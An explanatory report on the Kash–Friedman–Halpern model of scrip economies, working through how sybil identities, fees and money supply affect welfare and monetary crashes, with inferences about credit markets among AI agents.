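# Sybil identities in credit-based markets among AI agents

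## What is a scrip economy, and what is a sybil?

A scrip economy is a market whose participants earn an internal currency, called scrip, by working for others and spend it on having work done for themselves. Scrip buys nothing outside the market. In *An Equilibrium Analysis of Scrip Systems*, Kash, Friedman and Halpern (2012) list examples ranging from company towns short of government money to the sharing of computer time at Harvard University in the 1960s. A sybil is an extra identity in such a market, an additional account whose owner already has one.

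Between 2006 and 2012, Ian Kash, Eric Friedman and Joseph Halpern built a mathematical model of scrip economies and used it to study, among other things, how sybils affect them. They had file-sharing networks in mind. The model can also describe a market in which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for an owner, buy services from one another, although how well it fits such a market is debatable.

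### Free riding, and why payment helps

In a peer-to-peer network, users download files from one another's computers. Uploading a file uses the sender's bandwidth, sometimes carries the risk of a lawsuit, and brings the sender nothing in return. Many users therefore download without sharing, which economists call free riding. Friedman, Halpern and Kash (2006), in *Efficiency and Nash Equilibria in a Scrip System for P2P Networks*, cite measurements from Gnutella, an early peer-to-peer network, where almost 70 percent of users shared no files and the top 1 percent of sharing hosts supplied nearly half of all responses. The network would lose much of its service if those few hosts left.

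Designers had already tried barter and reputation. BitTorrent uses barter, with people who are downloading the same file swapping pieces the others lack. Only users who want the same file at the same time can trade, so barter works well for popular files and badly for unpopular ones. Kazaa used reputation, rating users by comparing what they uploaded with what they downloaded. It gave newcomers an average rating so as not to punish them. Users found that they could free ride until their rating fell, delete their records, and return as new users with an average rating. This trick, called whitewashing, made Kazaa's ratings useless.

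Scrip avoids both difficulties. A user who serves a stranger today can spend the payment with a different stranger next week, and nobody has to remember who did what for whom. Scrip also resists whitewashing if newcomers start with nothing, because someone who abandons an empty account just gets another empty one.

But payment does not motivate people who can get the service free. Kash, Friedman and Halpern (2012), in *Optimizing Scrip Systems*, prove that a large enough group of altruists, users who serve everyone whether or not they can pay, leaves nobody else a reason to work. In their example, each user can serve 1 percent of requests, a worker loses a tenth as much utility from doing a job as the requester gains, and everyone wants one service a day. About 1,150 altruists are then enough, however large the network is. So adding scrip to a network like Gnutella would change little while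 the generous 1 percent of its users stayed.

### The babysitting co-op

The best-known scrip economy was a babysitting co-op in Washington. *Monetary Theory and the Great Capitol Hill Baby Sitting Co-op Crisis* (Sweeney and Sweeney, 1977) described the co-op, to which the Sweeneys belonged, and the economist Paul Krugman later made it famous in Slate and elsewhere. About 150 couples, many with jobs connected to Congress, looked after one another's children. Couples earned coupons by babysitting for others and spent them on babysitting for their own children, at one coupon per half hour.

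At first the co-op had too few coupons. It collected dues in scrip, and for reasons connected with those dues, the number of coupons in circulation fell. Most couples wanted to save coupons for the evenings that mattered to them, so they stayed at home and offered to sit. But couples could earn coupons only when others went out, so as more couples stayed home, coupons became harder to earn and people held on to them more tightly. The members, many of them lawyers, first passed a rule that each couple must go out at least twice a month, but it did not work. Then the co-op issued more coupons, which solved the problem. Couples with coupons saved went out more, which gave others the chance to earn.

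The co-op kept adding scrip after the scrip shortage had ended. New members now received thirty hours' worth and had to return only twenty when they left, so each couple that joined and later left added ten hours of scrip to circulation. After a few years most couples had all the scrip they expected to use. They saw no reason to give up an evening to earn more, and couples who wanted to go out could not find a sitter. *The baby sitting co-op story, examined in light of the original source* (2011), on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reproduces the Sweeneys' diagnosis that the co-op's constitution fixed the price at one unit per half hour, so "inflation is suppressed, and shortages are found."

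### One round of the model

Kash and colleagues turn this story into a game played in rounds, with one request per round.

1. A random draw selects one agent to want a service. Agents with higher request rates come up more often.
2. Each of the other agents either can or cannot serve this particular request. Chance decides this separately for every agent and every round.
3. The agents that can serve decide whether to volunteer.
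4. If the requester has at least one unit of scrip and somebody has volunteered, a second draw selects one volunteer to do the job.
5. The requester pays that volunteer one unit. The price is always one unit.

If the requester has no scrip, or nobody volunteers, the round ends without any service. The second draw can be uneven because each agent has a selection weight. A volunteer's chance of getting the job is its weight divided by the total weight of all the volunteers. With three volunteers of weights 1, 1 and 2, the chances are 25, 25 and 50 percent. A higher weight might stand for a faster connection or a better-known name.

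Six numbers describe an agent. The right-hand column gives the values Kash and colleagues use for most of their sybil calculations, which assume a market of 10,000 identical agents. They chose these values purely as an illustration.

| Parameter | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Cost, α | The utility an agent loses by doing one job | 0.08 |
| Ability, β | The chance that the agent can serve a given request | 0.01 |
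| Benefit, γ | The utility it gains when someone serves its own request; always greater than α | 1 |
| Patience, δ | What a unit of utility one period from now is worth to it today | 0.97 |
| Request rate, ρ | How often it wants service, relative to the others | 1 |
| Selection weight, χ | How likely it is to get a job it volunteers for, relative to the others | 1 |

A period here is roughly the time in which an average agent makes one request. Agents get no benefit from the work itself and value scrip only for the service it will buy.

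The model simplifies reality in some ways. A user who lacks a file today will probably lack it tomorrow, but in the model, agents' ability to serve requests varies at random. Kash and colleagues expect their results to hold if such correlations are small. Requesters also cannot choose who serves them, and the draw among volunteers ignores how much scrip each one holds. Changing either rule would break the symmetries the mathematics relies on, and letting requesters choose would also give agents new ways to act strategically.

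### Thresholds and equilibrium

A strategy in this game is a rule for when to volunteer. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which no single agent would gain by changing only its own. The game always has an equilibrium that benefits nobody, in which no agent ever volunteers. If nobody else works, scrip buys nothing, so an agent has no reason to earn any.

The interesting equilibria consist of threshold strategies. An agent with threshold k volunteers only while its balance is below k. With a low balance it risks a run of requests that it cannot pay for. With a high one, it would bear the cost of a job now for the sake of a unit that it will not need for a long time. Kash and colleagues make the balance between the two exact. The threshold k is the largest balance for which

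α ≤ γ × E[d^J],

where J is the number of rounds until an agent that starts with that balance runs out of scrip, d is the discount for one round of waiting, and E stands for the average over the chances involved. The left side is the cost of working today. The right side is what one more service will be worth, marked down for the wait, since an extra unit helps only after the agent has used up those it already holds. With the values in the table the discount must leave at least 8 percent of the benefit. At a patience of 0.97 a benefit shrinks to 8 percent in about 83 periods, so an agent that knew it would need the extra unit sooner than that would take the job.

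An agent's best threshold also depends on the thresholds of others. When other agents raise theirs, more of them compete for each job, so any one agent earns less often and does best to keep a larger reserve by raising its own threshold. Economists call this property strategic complementarity, and it gives a way to find an equilibrium. The procedure starts by assuming that every agent always volunteers, then works out each agent's best reply, then the best replies to those, and so on until nothing changes. It ends at the equilibrium with the highest thresholds, and Kash, Friedman and Halpern base most of their later results on that equilibrium.

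They prove that such an equilibrium with trade exists if the market is large and the agents are patient enough. The equilibrium is approximate, meaning that an agent could gain at most a very small amount by deviating. If agents care too little about the future, the only equilibrium is the useless one, in which nobody works. The proof also assumes that each agent decides for itself, which is one of several reasons to doubt whether Nash equilibrium suits agents that share an owner.

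### How many requests get served

Suppose that all agents are alike. A served request adds γ to the requester's utility and takes α from the worker's, so the participants together gain γ − α. An unserved request adds nothing. A request can fail because nobody both can and will serve it, but in a large market this almost never happens: with β at 0.01 and 1,000 agents below their thresholds, an able volunteer turns up for 99.99 percent of requests. Nearly all failures come from requesters with empty balances. Social welfare, the sum of all participants' utilities, therefore grows in each round by about

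(1 − share of agents with no money) × (γ − α).

The share of agents with no money depends on how scrip is distributed among them, which Kash and colleagues work out using an argument from statistical physics. They show that, for identical agents, every division of the scrip that the thresholds permit is equally likely in the long run. Patterns that can arise in many ways therefore occur much more often than the rest. For example, if a market of 1,000 agents has two units of scrip, there are 499,500 ways for two different agents to hold one each, but only 1,000 ways for a single agent to hold both.

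With more agents and more scrip, the market spends almost all its time close to one distribution, in which the share of agents holding i units is proportional to x^i, with x chosen to match the average holding. The market also gets there quickly. In one simulation, 1,000 agents with a threshold of 5 each started with either zero or five units, for an average of two. After three rounds per agent, the distance from the predicted distribution had fallen to 0.001.

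For example, suppose the threshold k is 8 and the money per agent m, which is the total scrip divided by the number of real participants, is 4. The average balance is then exactly half the threshold, so x equals 1 and the balances spread evenly over the nine possible values from 0 to 8. One agent in nine has no scrip, so one request in nine fails and about 89 percent succeed. With γ = 1 and α = 0.08, an average round adds 0.82 to social welfare, compared with 0.92 if every request succeeded. Another one in nine agents is at the threshold and declines to work, but the other eight in nine, including those with no scrip, are more than enough to serve everyone.

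The number 8 is only an illustration. In the model nobody sets k by hand; it follows from the six parameters and from m.

### Why more money helps, and then stops trade

By the same formula, with the threshold still at 8, 31 percent of agents are broke when m = 2, 11 percent when m = 4, as above, and 2 percent when m = 6. With more scrip, fewer agents are broke and agents provide more service, as the co-op found when it first printed coupons.

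Agents lower their thresholds when there is more scrip. More requesters can pay and fewer agents want to work, so those who still volunteer earn a unit quickly and need less of a reserve. This does no harm at first, and Kash and colleagues prove that as long as trade continues, the share of broke agents never rises when m, the average amount of scrip per agent, increases. But the threshold has to stay above m. If every agent stopped working at six units and there were six units per agent, all of them would soon hold six and nobody would volunteer again.

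There is accordingly a critical level of money per agent. Below it an equilibrium with trade exists. Above it the only threshold equilibrium left is the one in which nobody works, and no request gets served. Kash and colleagues call this a monetary crash, and it is abrupt. Each small addition of scrip lowers the best reply to any given threshold, and at some point no threshold above zero is a best reply to itself any longer. In their market of 10,000 agents, with the values in the table, trade goes on at 10.25 units per agent and has ceased at 10.5. (Since trade at 10.25 requires a threshold of at least 11, and thresholds never rise when money is added, those agents would use at least 11 at m = 4 as well. The threshold of 8 belongs to agents with less patience or costlier work.)

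Welfare is highest when the amount of scrip is just below the critical level. But at that amount, all trade ends if the market's operator slightly misjudges the participants or if the participants change slightly. Kash and colleagues advise keeping the amount of scrip somewhat below this optimum.

All this depends on the fixed price. A couple on Capitol Hill who could not find a sitter could not offer two coupons for the half hour. Kash and colleagues expect that if the price could move, extra scrip would raise it, so each unit would buy less and agents would have a reason to earn again, but they do not prove this. They keep the price fixed partly for convenience, because an agent then needs only one threshold rather than a bidding plan. Kash, Friedman and Halpern (2007), in *Optimizing Scrip Systems*, an earlier paper with the same main title, add that haggling over every job in a large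 system is itself burdensome. Free prices can also lead to speculation, and where few agents can serve a request, they may form a cartel.

As a middle course, the operator can fix the price but adjust it from time to time. Raising the price of a job from one unit to two has the same effect as halving everyone's scrip, so an operator who sees volunteers disappear can raise the price instead of confiscating scrip.

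A crash also requires work to be a burden. *The Great Capitol Hill Baby Sitting Co-op* (Hens, Schenk-Hoppé and Vogt, 2007) studied another fixed-price market, partly through experiments, and also proved that an optimum quantity of money exists. Kash and colleagues point out that its model has no crashes of this kind because serving others is no burden in it.

### Identities, owners, sybils, copies and collusion

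So far each participant has had one account. Suppose instead that one participant has several, in a market where AI agents check one another's computer code for credits.

An identity is an account that the market treats as one participant. Its owner is the person, firm or AI agent that controls it and collects the gains. An owner may control more than one identity. For example, a small software company is an owner if it enters a code-checking agent in the market and keeps the credits the agent earns.

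A sybil is an extra identity that an owner runs beside the first. The word comes from the title of a book about a woman diagnosed with dissociative identity disorder. If the company registers its agent again under another name, both accounts lead to the same running program. The program can check no more code than before, but the draw for each job may now include two entries from the company. In the model, sybils affect the economy only through the selection weight. They can harm the other participants, help them, or cause a crash, depending on how many sybils there are and how much scrip there is.

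A copy differs from a sybil in that it is another running instance of an AI agent, able to do work of its own. If the company starts its code checker on a second server, it can check two programs at once. If the second instance works behind the existing account, no new participant appears in the market. If it gets its own account, the company has gained both a sybil and extra capacity.

In collusion, several agents pool their scrip and act for their joint gain. For example, the code checkers of five companies might agree to share a balance, so that any of them could buy a check as long as the pool was not empty. Kash and colleagues find that this mostly benefits outsiders too, because agents that can lend to one another work less often and leave more jobs for the rest. The exception is a group whose members can pass jobs to one another, so that each member acts as a sybil for the others.

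Sybils need to be reconsidered for AI agents because an owner can duplicate an agent for little more than the cost of the computing it uses, and the duplicate can do real work as well as hold an account. In Kash, Friedman and Halpern's model, sybils add accounts but no capacity to do work, so any conclusion about a market of such agents is an inference from the model's theorems and holds only as far as its assumptions do.

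## What does an agent gain by adding identities?

An agent appears at first to gain nothing by adding identities. New accounts in this market open with a balance of zero, so a sybil brings no scrip with it. (Giving newcomers opening credits would reward owners for opening accounts.) Accounts can earn only by working, so an owner who wants ten units must do ten jobs, whether it collects the payments in one account or in five. A mechanism is sybil-proof if no owner gains by using more than one identity. Friedman and colleagues therefore call their system "essentially sybil-proof", though only "in a naive sense".

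Friedman and colleagues then looked for less direct gains. In their model, extra accounts would make more requests, but they dismissed this as an artefact, because owning a second account does not make anyone want more files. An owner might also manipulate the price. If the operator lowers the price of a job whenever the number of accounts grows, an owner could earn scrip while the price is high, then open many accounts to lower the price and spend the scrip. They did not calculate the gain from this, and in a large network moving the price would take a great many accounts.

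The most important gain is a better chance of being drawn for the next job, because an owner can have several accounts among the volunteers. The job still takes effort and pays one unit, but sybils shorten the time an owner with an empty balance must wait for work before it can buy anything.

### Selection weight and the earning ratio

Kash, Friedman and Halpern (2009), in *Manipulating Scrip Systems*, worked out how much an agent gains by adding sybils. They assume that each sybil is as likely to get a job as the original account, so an owner with selection weight χ that adds s sybils has a total weight of (1 + s)χ. The owner still wants service as often as before, loses as much utility by doing a job, and can serve the same requests.

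An agent's chance of earning rises almost in proportion to its weight when it adds a few identities. Against 100 other volunteers of weight 1, an agent with one identity gets the job 1 time in 101, and with three identities it gets the job 3 times in 103, which is 2.94 times as often. The gain is less than proportional when the agent adds a very large number of identities. With 100 identities against the same rivals, it would get half the jobs it volunteered for, which is about 50 times its original share rather than 100 times.

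The value of the extra jobs depends on two probabilities, both measured per round. p_e is the chance that the agent earns a unit if it volunteers, and p_s is the chance that it wants a service that another agent can and will provide, and so needs a unit to spend. The earning ratio is r = p_e / p_s. Sybils raise p_e without changing p_s, so one sybil roughly doubles r and two roughly triple it.

### What share of requests succeed

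An agent's balance goes up by one when it works and down by one when it buys. The balance follows a random walk between zero and the threshold k, which yields an exact formula.

Let π_i be the share of time that the agent spends with i units. In the long run its balance must rise from i to i + 1 as often as it falls from i + 1 to i, since it cannot climb the same step twice without coming down in between. Therefore

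π_i × p_e = π_(i+1) × p_s, which gives π_(i+1) = r × π_i.

Each balance is r times as common as the one below it. The shares add up to 1, so π_0 × (1 + r + r² + … + r^k) = 1, and the agent is broke for a share of the time equal to

π_0 = (1 − r) / (1 − r^(k+1)).

Leave aside requests that nobody else can or will serve. Any other request fails only if the agent is broke when it arises, so the share that succeed is 1 − π_0, or

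(r − r^(k+1)) / (1 − r^(k+1)).

When r = 1, all k + 1 balances are equally common and the share is k/(k + 1). With a threshold of k = 8, the share is eight requests in nine, as in the earlier example with four units per agent.

An agent with a threshold of 5 that earns half as readily as it needs to spend (r = 0.5) holds 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 units in the proportions 32 : 16 : 8 : 4 : 2 : 1. It has no units 32/63 of the time, so 49 percent of its requests succeed. Adding identities changes these figures as follows.

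| Identities | Earning ratio r | Requests that succeed | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 49% | |
| 2 | 1 | 83% | 34 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 95% | 12 |
| 4 | 2 | 98% | 3 |
| 8 | 4 | 99.9% | 1.5 for the last four identities together |

An agent gains more from its first sybil than from all the others combined. While r is well below 1, the agent can buy only about as much as it earns, so each extra job allows an extra purchase. Once r passes 1, the agent can nearly always pay, so further chances to work help it little. Kash and colleagues plotted utility against p_e in their market of 10,000 agents and found the same pattern, with utility rising in a nearly straight line, bending when p_e came close to p_s, and then flattening.

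The table simplifies by raising r in strict proportion to the number of identities and keeping the threshold at 5. An owner who finds work easily needs less of a reserve and would choose a lower threshold. A few more of its requests would fail, but it could put off some work. Because the owner could still keep the threshold at 5, being able to choose can only make sybils more attractive than they appear in the table.

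### What a cost per identity does

Suppose that keeping a sybil reduces its owner's utility by 0.05 for each request the owner makes. Each extra request that succeeds adds 0.92, the benefit of 1 from the service minus the 0.08 lost in earning the unit of credit. For the owner in the table, the first sybil then adds 0.31 per request, the second 0.11 and the third 0.03. The owner would create only two, because the third adds less than the 0.05 lost by keeping it.

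An agent that could create sybils for free would never have a reason to stop. Even the fiftieth sybil would bring a small benefit. Extra selection weight cannot hurt an owner, because an owner who gets too many jobs can decline to volunteer some of the time. Kash and colleagues conclude that if sybils are free, creating as many as possible is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is the best choice whatever the other owners do.

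A market's operator therefore needs to know how large the cost of an identity must be. Kash and colleagues argue that a modest cost "will often be enough", at least for typical users. They mention Credence, a reputation system for file sharing, which required users to solve a cryptographic puzzle for each new identity before it could join. Friedman and colleagues had suggested a small continuing charge for being present in the network, to reflect the expense of routing messages to each member.

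### Why sybils spread

Sybils add entries to the draw without adding jobs, so when some owners add them, everyone else gets a smaller share of the work and a lower earning ratio. That drop makes a first sybil more valuable to each owner who still has none.

Suppose every owner starts with a threshold of 5 and r = 1, so that 83 percent of requests succeed. Adding a first sybil would raise an owner's success rate to 98 percent, a gain of 15 points. If 40 percent of owners then add two sybils each, the average weight per owner rises from 1 to 1.8. If everybody volunteers as often as before, r falls to 1/1.8, or 0.56, for an owner without sybils, and only 54 percent of its requests succeed. Adding a first sybil would now raise that rate to 87 percent, a gain of 33 points, which is more than twice the gain when nobody else had sybils.

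This calculation overstates the harm, because owners with sybils reach their thresholds sooner and then drop out of the draw. When only a few owners have sybils, the effect on the rest is small. Kash and colleagues allow for this in their equilibrium calculations and still find that once a large share of owners have sybils, owners without them get very few chances to work.

The spread of sybils is also hard to reverse. If every owner adds one, all the weights double, nobody's chance of a job changes, and everyone is back at 83 percent with an extra account to maintain. But an owner who gave up its sybil on its own would fall to r = 0.5 and 49 percent. Suppose a sybil costs 0.2 per request. That would keep sybils out of a market that has none, since the first would bring its owner only 0.14, but it would not remove them once everyone has one, since an owner would lose 0.31 by giving its sybil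 up. (The figures again hold thresholds fixed.) Kash and colleagues do not give this example, but it fits their advice to discourage sybils early, before they start to spread.

### When is a modest cost enough?

Their claim about modest costs also depends on the money supply. They expect such a cost to work "with a well chosen value of m", because few agents then have a low earning ratio. The formula shows how much the choice of m matters. In the next table, the threshold is 8 again and only one owner in the market has sybils.

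| Money per agent | Success with no sybils | With one sybil | With two sybils |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69% | 98% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 89% | 99.8% | 99.99% |
| 6 | 98% | 99.98% | over 99.99% |

When scrip is scarce, the first sybil saves 29 of every hundred requests from going unmet, compared with two when scrip is plentiful. A charge of 0.05 per request would prevent sybils at six units of scrip per agent, but at two or four units each owner would still want one sybil. An operator can therefore discourage sybils by issuing more scrip, though this brings the market closer to a monetary crash.

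The argument for a modest cost holds when the money supply is generous and few sybils are already in the market. An operator whose market meets neither condition needs to charge much more.

### What "modest" means for software

Kash and colleagues were writing about people who share files, so applying their work to AI agents is inference. Even where accounts are free, the effort of filling in a form, confirming an address and remembering a password deters many people from opening a second one, but it does not deter a program. Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026, had about 1.5 million registered agents within days. According to eWeek's *Inside Moltbook* (2026), the security researcher Gal Nagli reported registering 500,000 accounts with a single agent. Fortune (2026) cites an analysis by the security firm Wiz that found roughly 17,000 people behind these agents, or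 88 agents each, and no real safeguards against mass creation. Moltbook is not a market, so the accounts were not competing for jobs, but they show how the number of accounts can grow when neither money nor effort limits it.

That leaves the operator's fee, or the computing power that a puzzle uses up. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a study of reputation among AI service providers, examined 66 million payments made through x402, a system that lets programs pay for web services. It found a median payment of one cent, and notes that the basic fee for recording a transaction or creating an account on a blockchain can be comparable to the payment itself. These buyers pay in digital dollars, not scrip, but the figures suggest that a "modest" joining fee could mean one about equal to the value of one service.

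Under the formula, with r = 1 and a threshold of 8, an owner would recover such a fee for its first sybil after about 10 requests. The second sybil would need nearly 600 requests, the third about 12,000 and the fourth more than 100,000. A person making one request a day would not bother with the second. A program making thousands of requests a day would recover the fee for its third sybil within days or weeks, after which the one-time fee would be no obstacle. The continuing charge that Friedman and colleagues proposed avoids this weakness if it grows with use.

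Even so, the fee would keep the number of sybils small. Together, an owner's sybils can't be worth more to it than the requests that would otherwise have failed, and the first few prevent nearly all of those failures. The ability to register thousands of accounts therefore matters less in a scrip market than it seems, provided each account costs something. The benefit is limited because the owner wants scrip only for its own purchases. In contests for a fixed reward, the benefit doesn't level off in this way, since every extra entry can keep adding to the owner's expected winnings.

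Existing registries of AI agents contain far larger holdings of identities than this reasoning would predict. Most of the evidence concerns ERC-8004, a standard for recording agents' identities and reputations on blockchains. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) counts more than 550,000 AI-agent identities in blockchain-based markets by October 2026 and describes them as cheap to create. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) found that the first 10,000 on the Ethereum blockchain appeared within 7.7 hours and belonged to 394 wallets, the largest of which held 779. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) followed the Ethereum registry until May 2026 and found that 446 batch transactions had created 48 percent of its 32,343 agents, with up to 182 in a single transaction.

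An owner looking for a better place in a draw for jobs would have no use for 779 identities if each cost anything. Many of the holdings seem to have other purposes. Xiong and colleagues found that only 3 percent of the agents on Ethereum had a valid registration file that declared a service, and more than half had never published a file. Some large holders are platforms that register identities for other people. On Base, another blockchain, an account linked to the platform Nookplot transferred 6,909 of its 6,975 identities to separate addresses. The registries therefore show that current fees do not prevent bulk registration, but they are weak evidence of how many sybils an owner would use to compete for work.

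### Advertising has the same effect

A high selection weight has the same effect in the formula whatever its cause. Kash and colleagues point out that their results apply equally to advertising, or to a claim about connection speed. If a provider that calls itself fast gets twice as many jobs as its equally capable rivals, it gains exactly what a sybil would have given it, and the rivals lose as much. Letting providers announce their speed can raise social welfare when speed improves the service, but it only moves work between providers when the slower one would have done just as well. Providers also have a strong incentive to lie if nobody can check the claim.

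This limits what a fee per identity can achieve. In the open markets that Ramji and colleagues studied, anyone can list a service under any description. An owner deterred by the fee for a second account could instead describe its first one as the fastest and most accurate code checker available. If requesters believed the description, the owner would gain as much as it would have from the second account.

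## When do sybils make everyone better off, and when do they stop trade?

Sybils also affect agents who have none. If only a few owners add sybils, social welfare can rise, and sometimes every participant gains. If many owners add them, the agents without sybils lose most of their service. If scrip is plentiful, even a few sybils can end all trade.

Kash and colleagues calculated all the figures for these effects from equilibria of the earlier market of 10,000 identical agents, with the same illustrative values and an average of four units of scrip per agent (m = 4). They ran no experiment and observed no real market.

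With these values, an agent without sybils does best to keep volunteering until it holds more than 20 units. It almost never gets that far, so the threshold hardly matters, and the formula for the distribution of scrip becomes very simple. If such agents hold M units on average, a share 1/(1 + M) of them are broke. With M = 4, one agent in five has no scrip and 80 percent of requests succeed. (The earlier figure of 89 percent assumed a threshold of 8. Agents with higher thresholds save more and leave less for everyone else.)

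The next table adds sybils. Its entries are approximate solutions of the same equations, calculated for this report because Kash and colleagues publish their results as curves. The entries agree with the turning points that Kash and colleagues report. The last column also measures social welfare.

| Owners with sybils | Sybils each | Threshold of sybil owners | Average balance, sybil owners | Average balance, others | Success, sybil owners | Success, others | Success, all |
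|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | | 4.0 | | 80% | 80% |
| 20% | 1 | 11 | 9.0 | 2.8 | 99.5% | 73% | 79% |
| 20% | 2 | 7 | 6.3 | 3.4 | 99.8% | 77% | 82% |
| 20% | 8 | 4 | 3.8 | 4.04 | over 99.9% | 80.2% | 84% |
| 40% | 2 | 19 | 9.3 | 0.5 | 95% | 33% | 58% |

### When many owners have sybils

In the last row, 40 percent of owners have two sybils each. Each of these owners has three entries in the draw, so together they have two thirds of all entries. An agent without sybils earns only about one unit for every three services it wants, and about a third of its requests succeed.

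The owners' gains are much smaller than these losses, because sybils reduce the total amount of work as well as moving it from one group to another. The owners with sybils compete mostly with each other, so each gets chances to earn scrip only about as often as it needs to spend it. A large reserve is therefore worthwhile, and they keep volunteering until they each hold 19 units. Together they end up with more than 90 percent of the scrip. Everyone else can rarely pay for anything, so there are fewer jobs, and scrip becomes harder to earn even for the owners with sybils. The share of requests that succeed falls from 80 to 58 percent.

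### When few owners have them

Kash and colleagues found that when only a fifth of owners have sybils, social welfare rises if each of these owners has at least two. Agents without sybils are still worse off with two per owner, and gain only when each sybil owner has at least eight. So beyond the first sybil, adding more reduces the harm to others.

Kash and colleagues give two reasons. An owner with many sybils needs only a small reserve, so it soon reaches its threshold and stops competing for jobs. It can also nearly always pay for the services it wants, which creates work for other agents.

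The table shows how much scrip the sybil owners hold. The total amount is fixed, so the more they hold, the less everyone else has. With one sybil each, the owners stop volunteering at about 11 units and hold 9 on average, more than twice the market's average of 4. With two sybils each, they hold about 6. With eight, they stop at 4 units and hold 3.8, slightly less than the market's average, so the others have slightly more than they would in a market without sybils.

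In Kash and colleagues' model, agents without sybils are in the same position as agents in a sybil-free market with the same average balance. They therefore gain from other owners' sybils if those owners hold less than the average amount of scrip, and lose if those owners hold more. Kash and colleagues do not put it this way.

Sybils can therefore make everyone better off, but the agents without them gain very little. Their success rate goes from 80 to about 80.2 percent, while the sybil owners' goes from 80 to nearly 100 percent. The calculation leaves out the cost of running eight extra accounts.

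A fee on identities could even produce the wrong number of sybils. At the earlier example's charge of 0.05 per request, it would be worthwhile for owners in this market to create only one sybil each. If a fifth of them did so, welfare would be slightly lower than with no sybils.

### Why the benefit ends at about a third

As more owners add sybils, they compete with each other for work and raise their thresholds. Kash and colleagues found that the benefit disappears suddenly when about a third of agents have sybils.

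The jump comes from strategic complementarity. When some sybil owners raise their thresholds, work becomes scarcer, so the others raise theirs too. If each owner has two sybils, the owners' threshold rises from about 8 units to about 16 when their share of the market passes a third. The share of requests that succeed drops from about 80 percent to below 60.

Some of this suddenness may come from choosing the equilibrium with the highest thresholds. When 40 percent of owners have two sybils each, the equations still have a solution with a threshold of 8, in which almost 80 percent of requests succeed. A market in which sybils spread slowly might stay near this better equilibrium for some time, but the model doesn't guarantee this, so an operator would be unwise to count on it.

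The amount of scrip also affects how many sybil owners are too many. Kash and colleagues report that with sybils, welfare is very low when there are two units of scrip per agent, but at four units it is higher than it would be without sybils. If a fifth of owners have two sybils each, the equations give a success rate of about 44 percent at two units, compared with 67 percent if nobody had sybils. Issuing more scrip is therefore one way to limit the damage.

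### How sybils cause a crash

Adding scrip brings the market closer to a monetary crash, and sybils lower the amount of scrip at which it crashes. Without sybils, the crash comes between 10.25 and 10.5 units of scrip per agent. Kash and colleagues calculated welfare only at multiples of 0.25, so the exact point is unknown. If a fifth of the agents create one sybil each, the market has already crashed at 9.5 units.

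At 9.5 units, a market without sybils works almost as well as it can. But if an operator chose this amount assuming one account per agent, and one in five agents opened a second account, all service would stop.

The crash has the same cause as the benefit. When scrip is this plentiful, an owner with one sybil finds work so easily that it stops volunteering at about 7 units and holds roughly 6.2. The other four fifths of the agents have to hold the rest, an average of (9.5 − 0.2 × 6.2)/0.8, or 10.3 units each, which is about the level at which a market without sybils crashes. Once these agents stop volunteering, the sybil owners cannot buy anything either, so they stop volunteering too.

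Other owners' sybils are most likely to help an agent when the market has a lot of scrip. At eight units per agent, one sybil each is enough to leave the others slightly better off, with about 8.3 units. But a market with that much scrip is also closer to crashing. Kash and colleagues conclude that raising the money supply to cope with sybils works only if the operator had set it cautiously to begin with.

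### Counting accounts instead of agents

So far, we have held the amount of scrip fixed as owners add sybils. But an operator can't see who owns each account, so it may mistake sybils for new users. Kash and colleagues warn that an operator who issues more scrip because of this mistake may cause a crash. They don't give figures, but we can calculate them from their results.

Suppose an operator aims for 8 units of scrip per account in a market of 10,000 agents, and has issued 80,000 units. Then 2,000 of the agents add one sybil each. The operator now counts 12,000 accounts and raises the total to 12,000 × 8 = 96,000 units. There are still only 10,000 agents, so the average is now 9.6 units per agent. When a fifth of agents have one sybil each, a market with 9.5 units per agent has already crashed. Kash and colleagues prove that once there is too much scrip for trade, adding more never brings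 trade back, so all service stops at 9.6 as well.

Neither change alone would have caused the crash. If the 2,000 new accounts had belonged to new users, there would have been 8 units per agent, as she intended. If nobody had had sybils, there would have been 9.6 units per agent, which is still below the crash point.

At least one scrip system had a rule that counted in this way. Vishnumurthy, Chandrakumar and Sirer (2003), in *KARMA*, designed a currency for file sharing that kept the amount of scrip per active node constant. Every few months, the system multiplied all balances by

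(old total scrip × new number of nodes) / (new total scrip × old number of nodes).

In the example above, where the sybils open with empty balances, the factor is (80,000 × 12,000)/(80,000 × 10,000) = 1.2, and 80,000 units become 96,000. KARMA had two protections that the example lacks. New nodes had to solve a cryptographic puzzle before joining, which slowed the creation of accounts, and providers set prices by bidding in auctions, so extra scrip would probably have raised prices rather than caused a crash. With a fixed price, the same rule would risk a crash.

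For markets of AI agents this is an inference, but the miscount could be far larger than 20 percent. On Moltbook, the forum with 88 registered agents per person, the operators could not even tell what kind of user an account belonged to. Fortune quotes Gal Nagli of Wiz as writing that the platform had no way to check whether an agent was an AI "or just a human with a script". An operator who issued scrip per account in a market like that could be wrong about the money per owner by a factor of 88. (Accounts that do separate work of their own would need a different count.)

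Kash and colleagues advise operators to keep watching how the market behaves instead of relying on a simple rule such as a fixed amount per account. In the model, an operator can learn about agents' thresholds from the number of agents at each balance, and so can notice that some agents have begun to stop earlier than the rest.

### More scrip can replace sybils

Kash and colleagues prove that an operator doesn't need to tolerate sybils to get the higher welfare they can bring, provided all agents are of one type, meaning that they differ only in whether they have sybils. If some of these agents have sybils, the same number each, and the market is in equilibrium, then there is another amount of scrip per agent at which the same agents, without any sybils, have an equilibrium with higher welfare.

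The proof puts every agent in the position of a sybil owner:

1. A sybil owner differs from other agents only in its chance of earning a unit when it volunteers, p_e. Everything else that affects its decisions is the same.
2. Now take a market without sybils in which every agent uses the sybil owners' threshold. If there is no scrip, nobody can pay, and p_e is zero. If every agent is at its threshold, nobody else volunteers, so an agent that did would get every job it was able to do, and p_e equals β.
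3. Between these two extremes p_e changes continuously with the amount of scrip. At some amount it must therefore equal the chance that the sybil owners had.
4. At that amount, every agent faces the same choice as a sybil owner did, so the sybil owners' threshold is the best one for everybody.
5. All agents now have the sybil owners' success rate, which was higher than the average in the market with sybils.

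(The amount found in step 3 may not come to a whole number of units in total. A slightly different amount and a larger market take care of that.)

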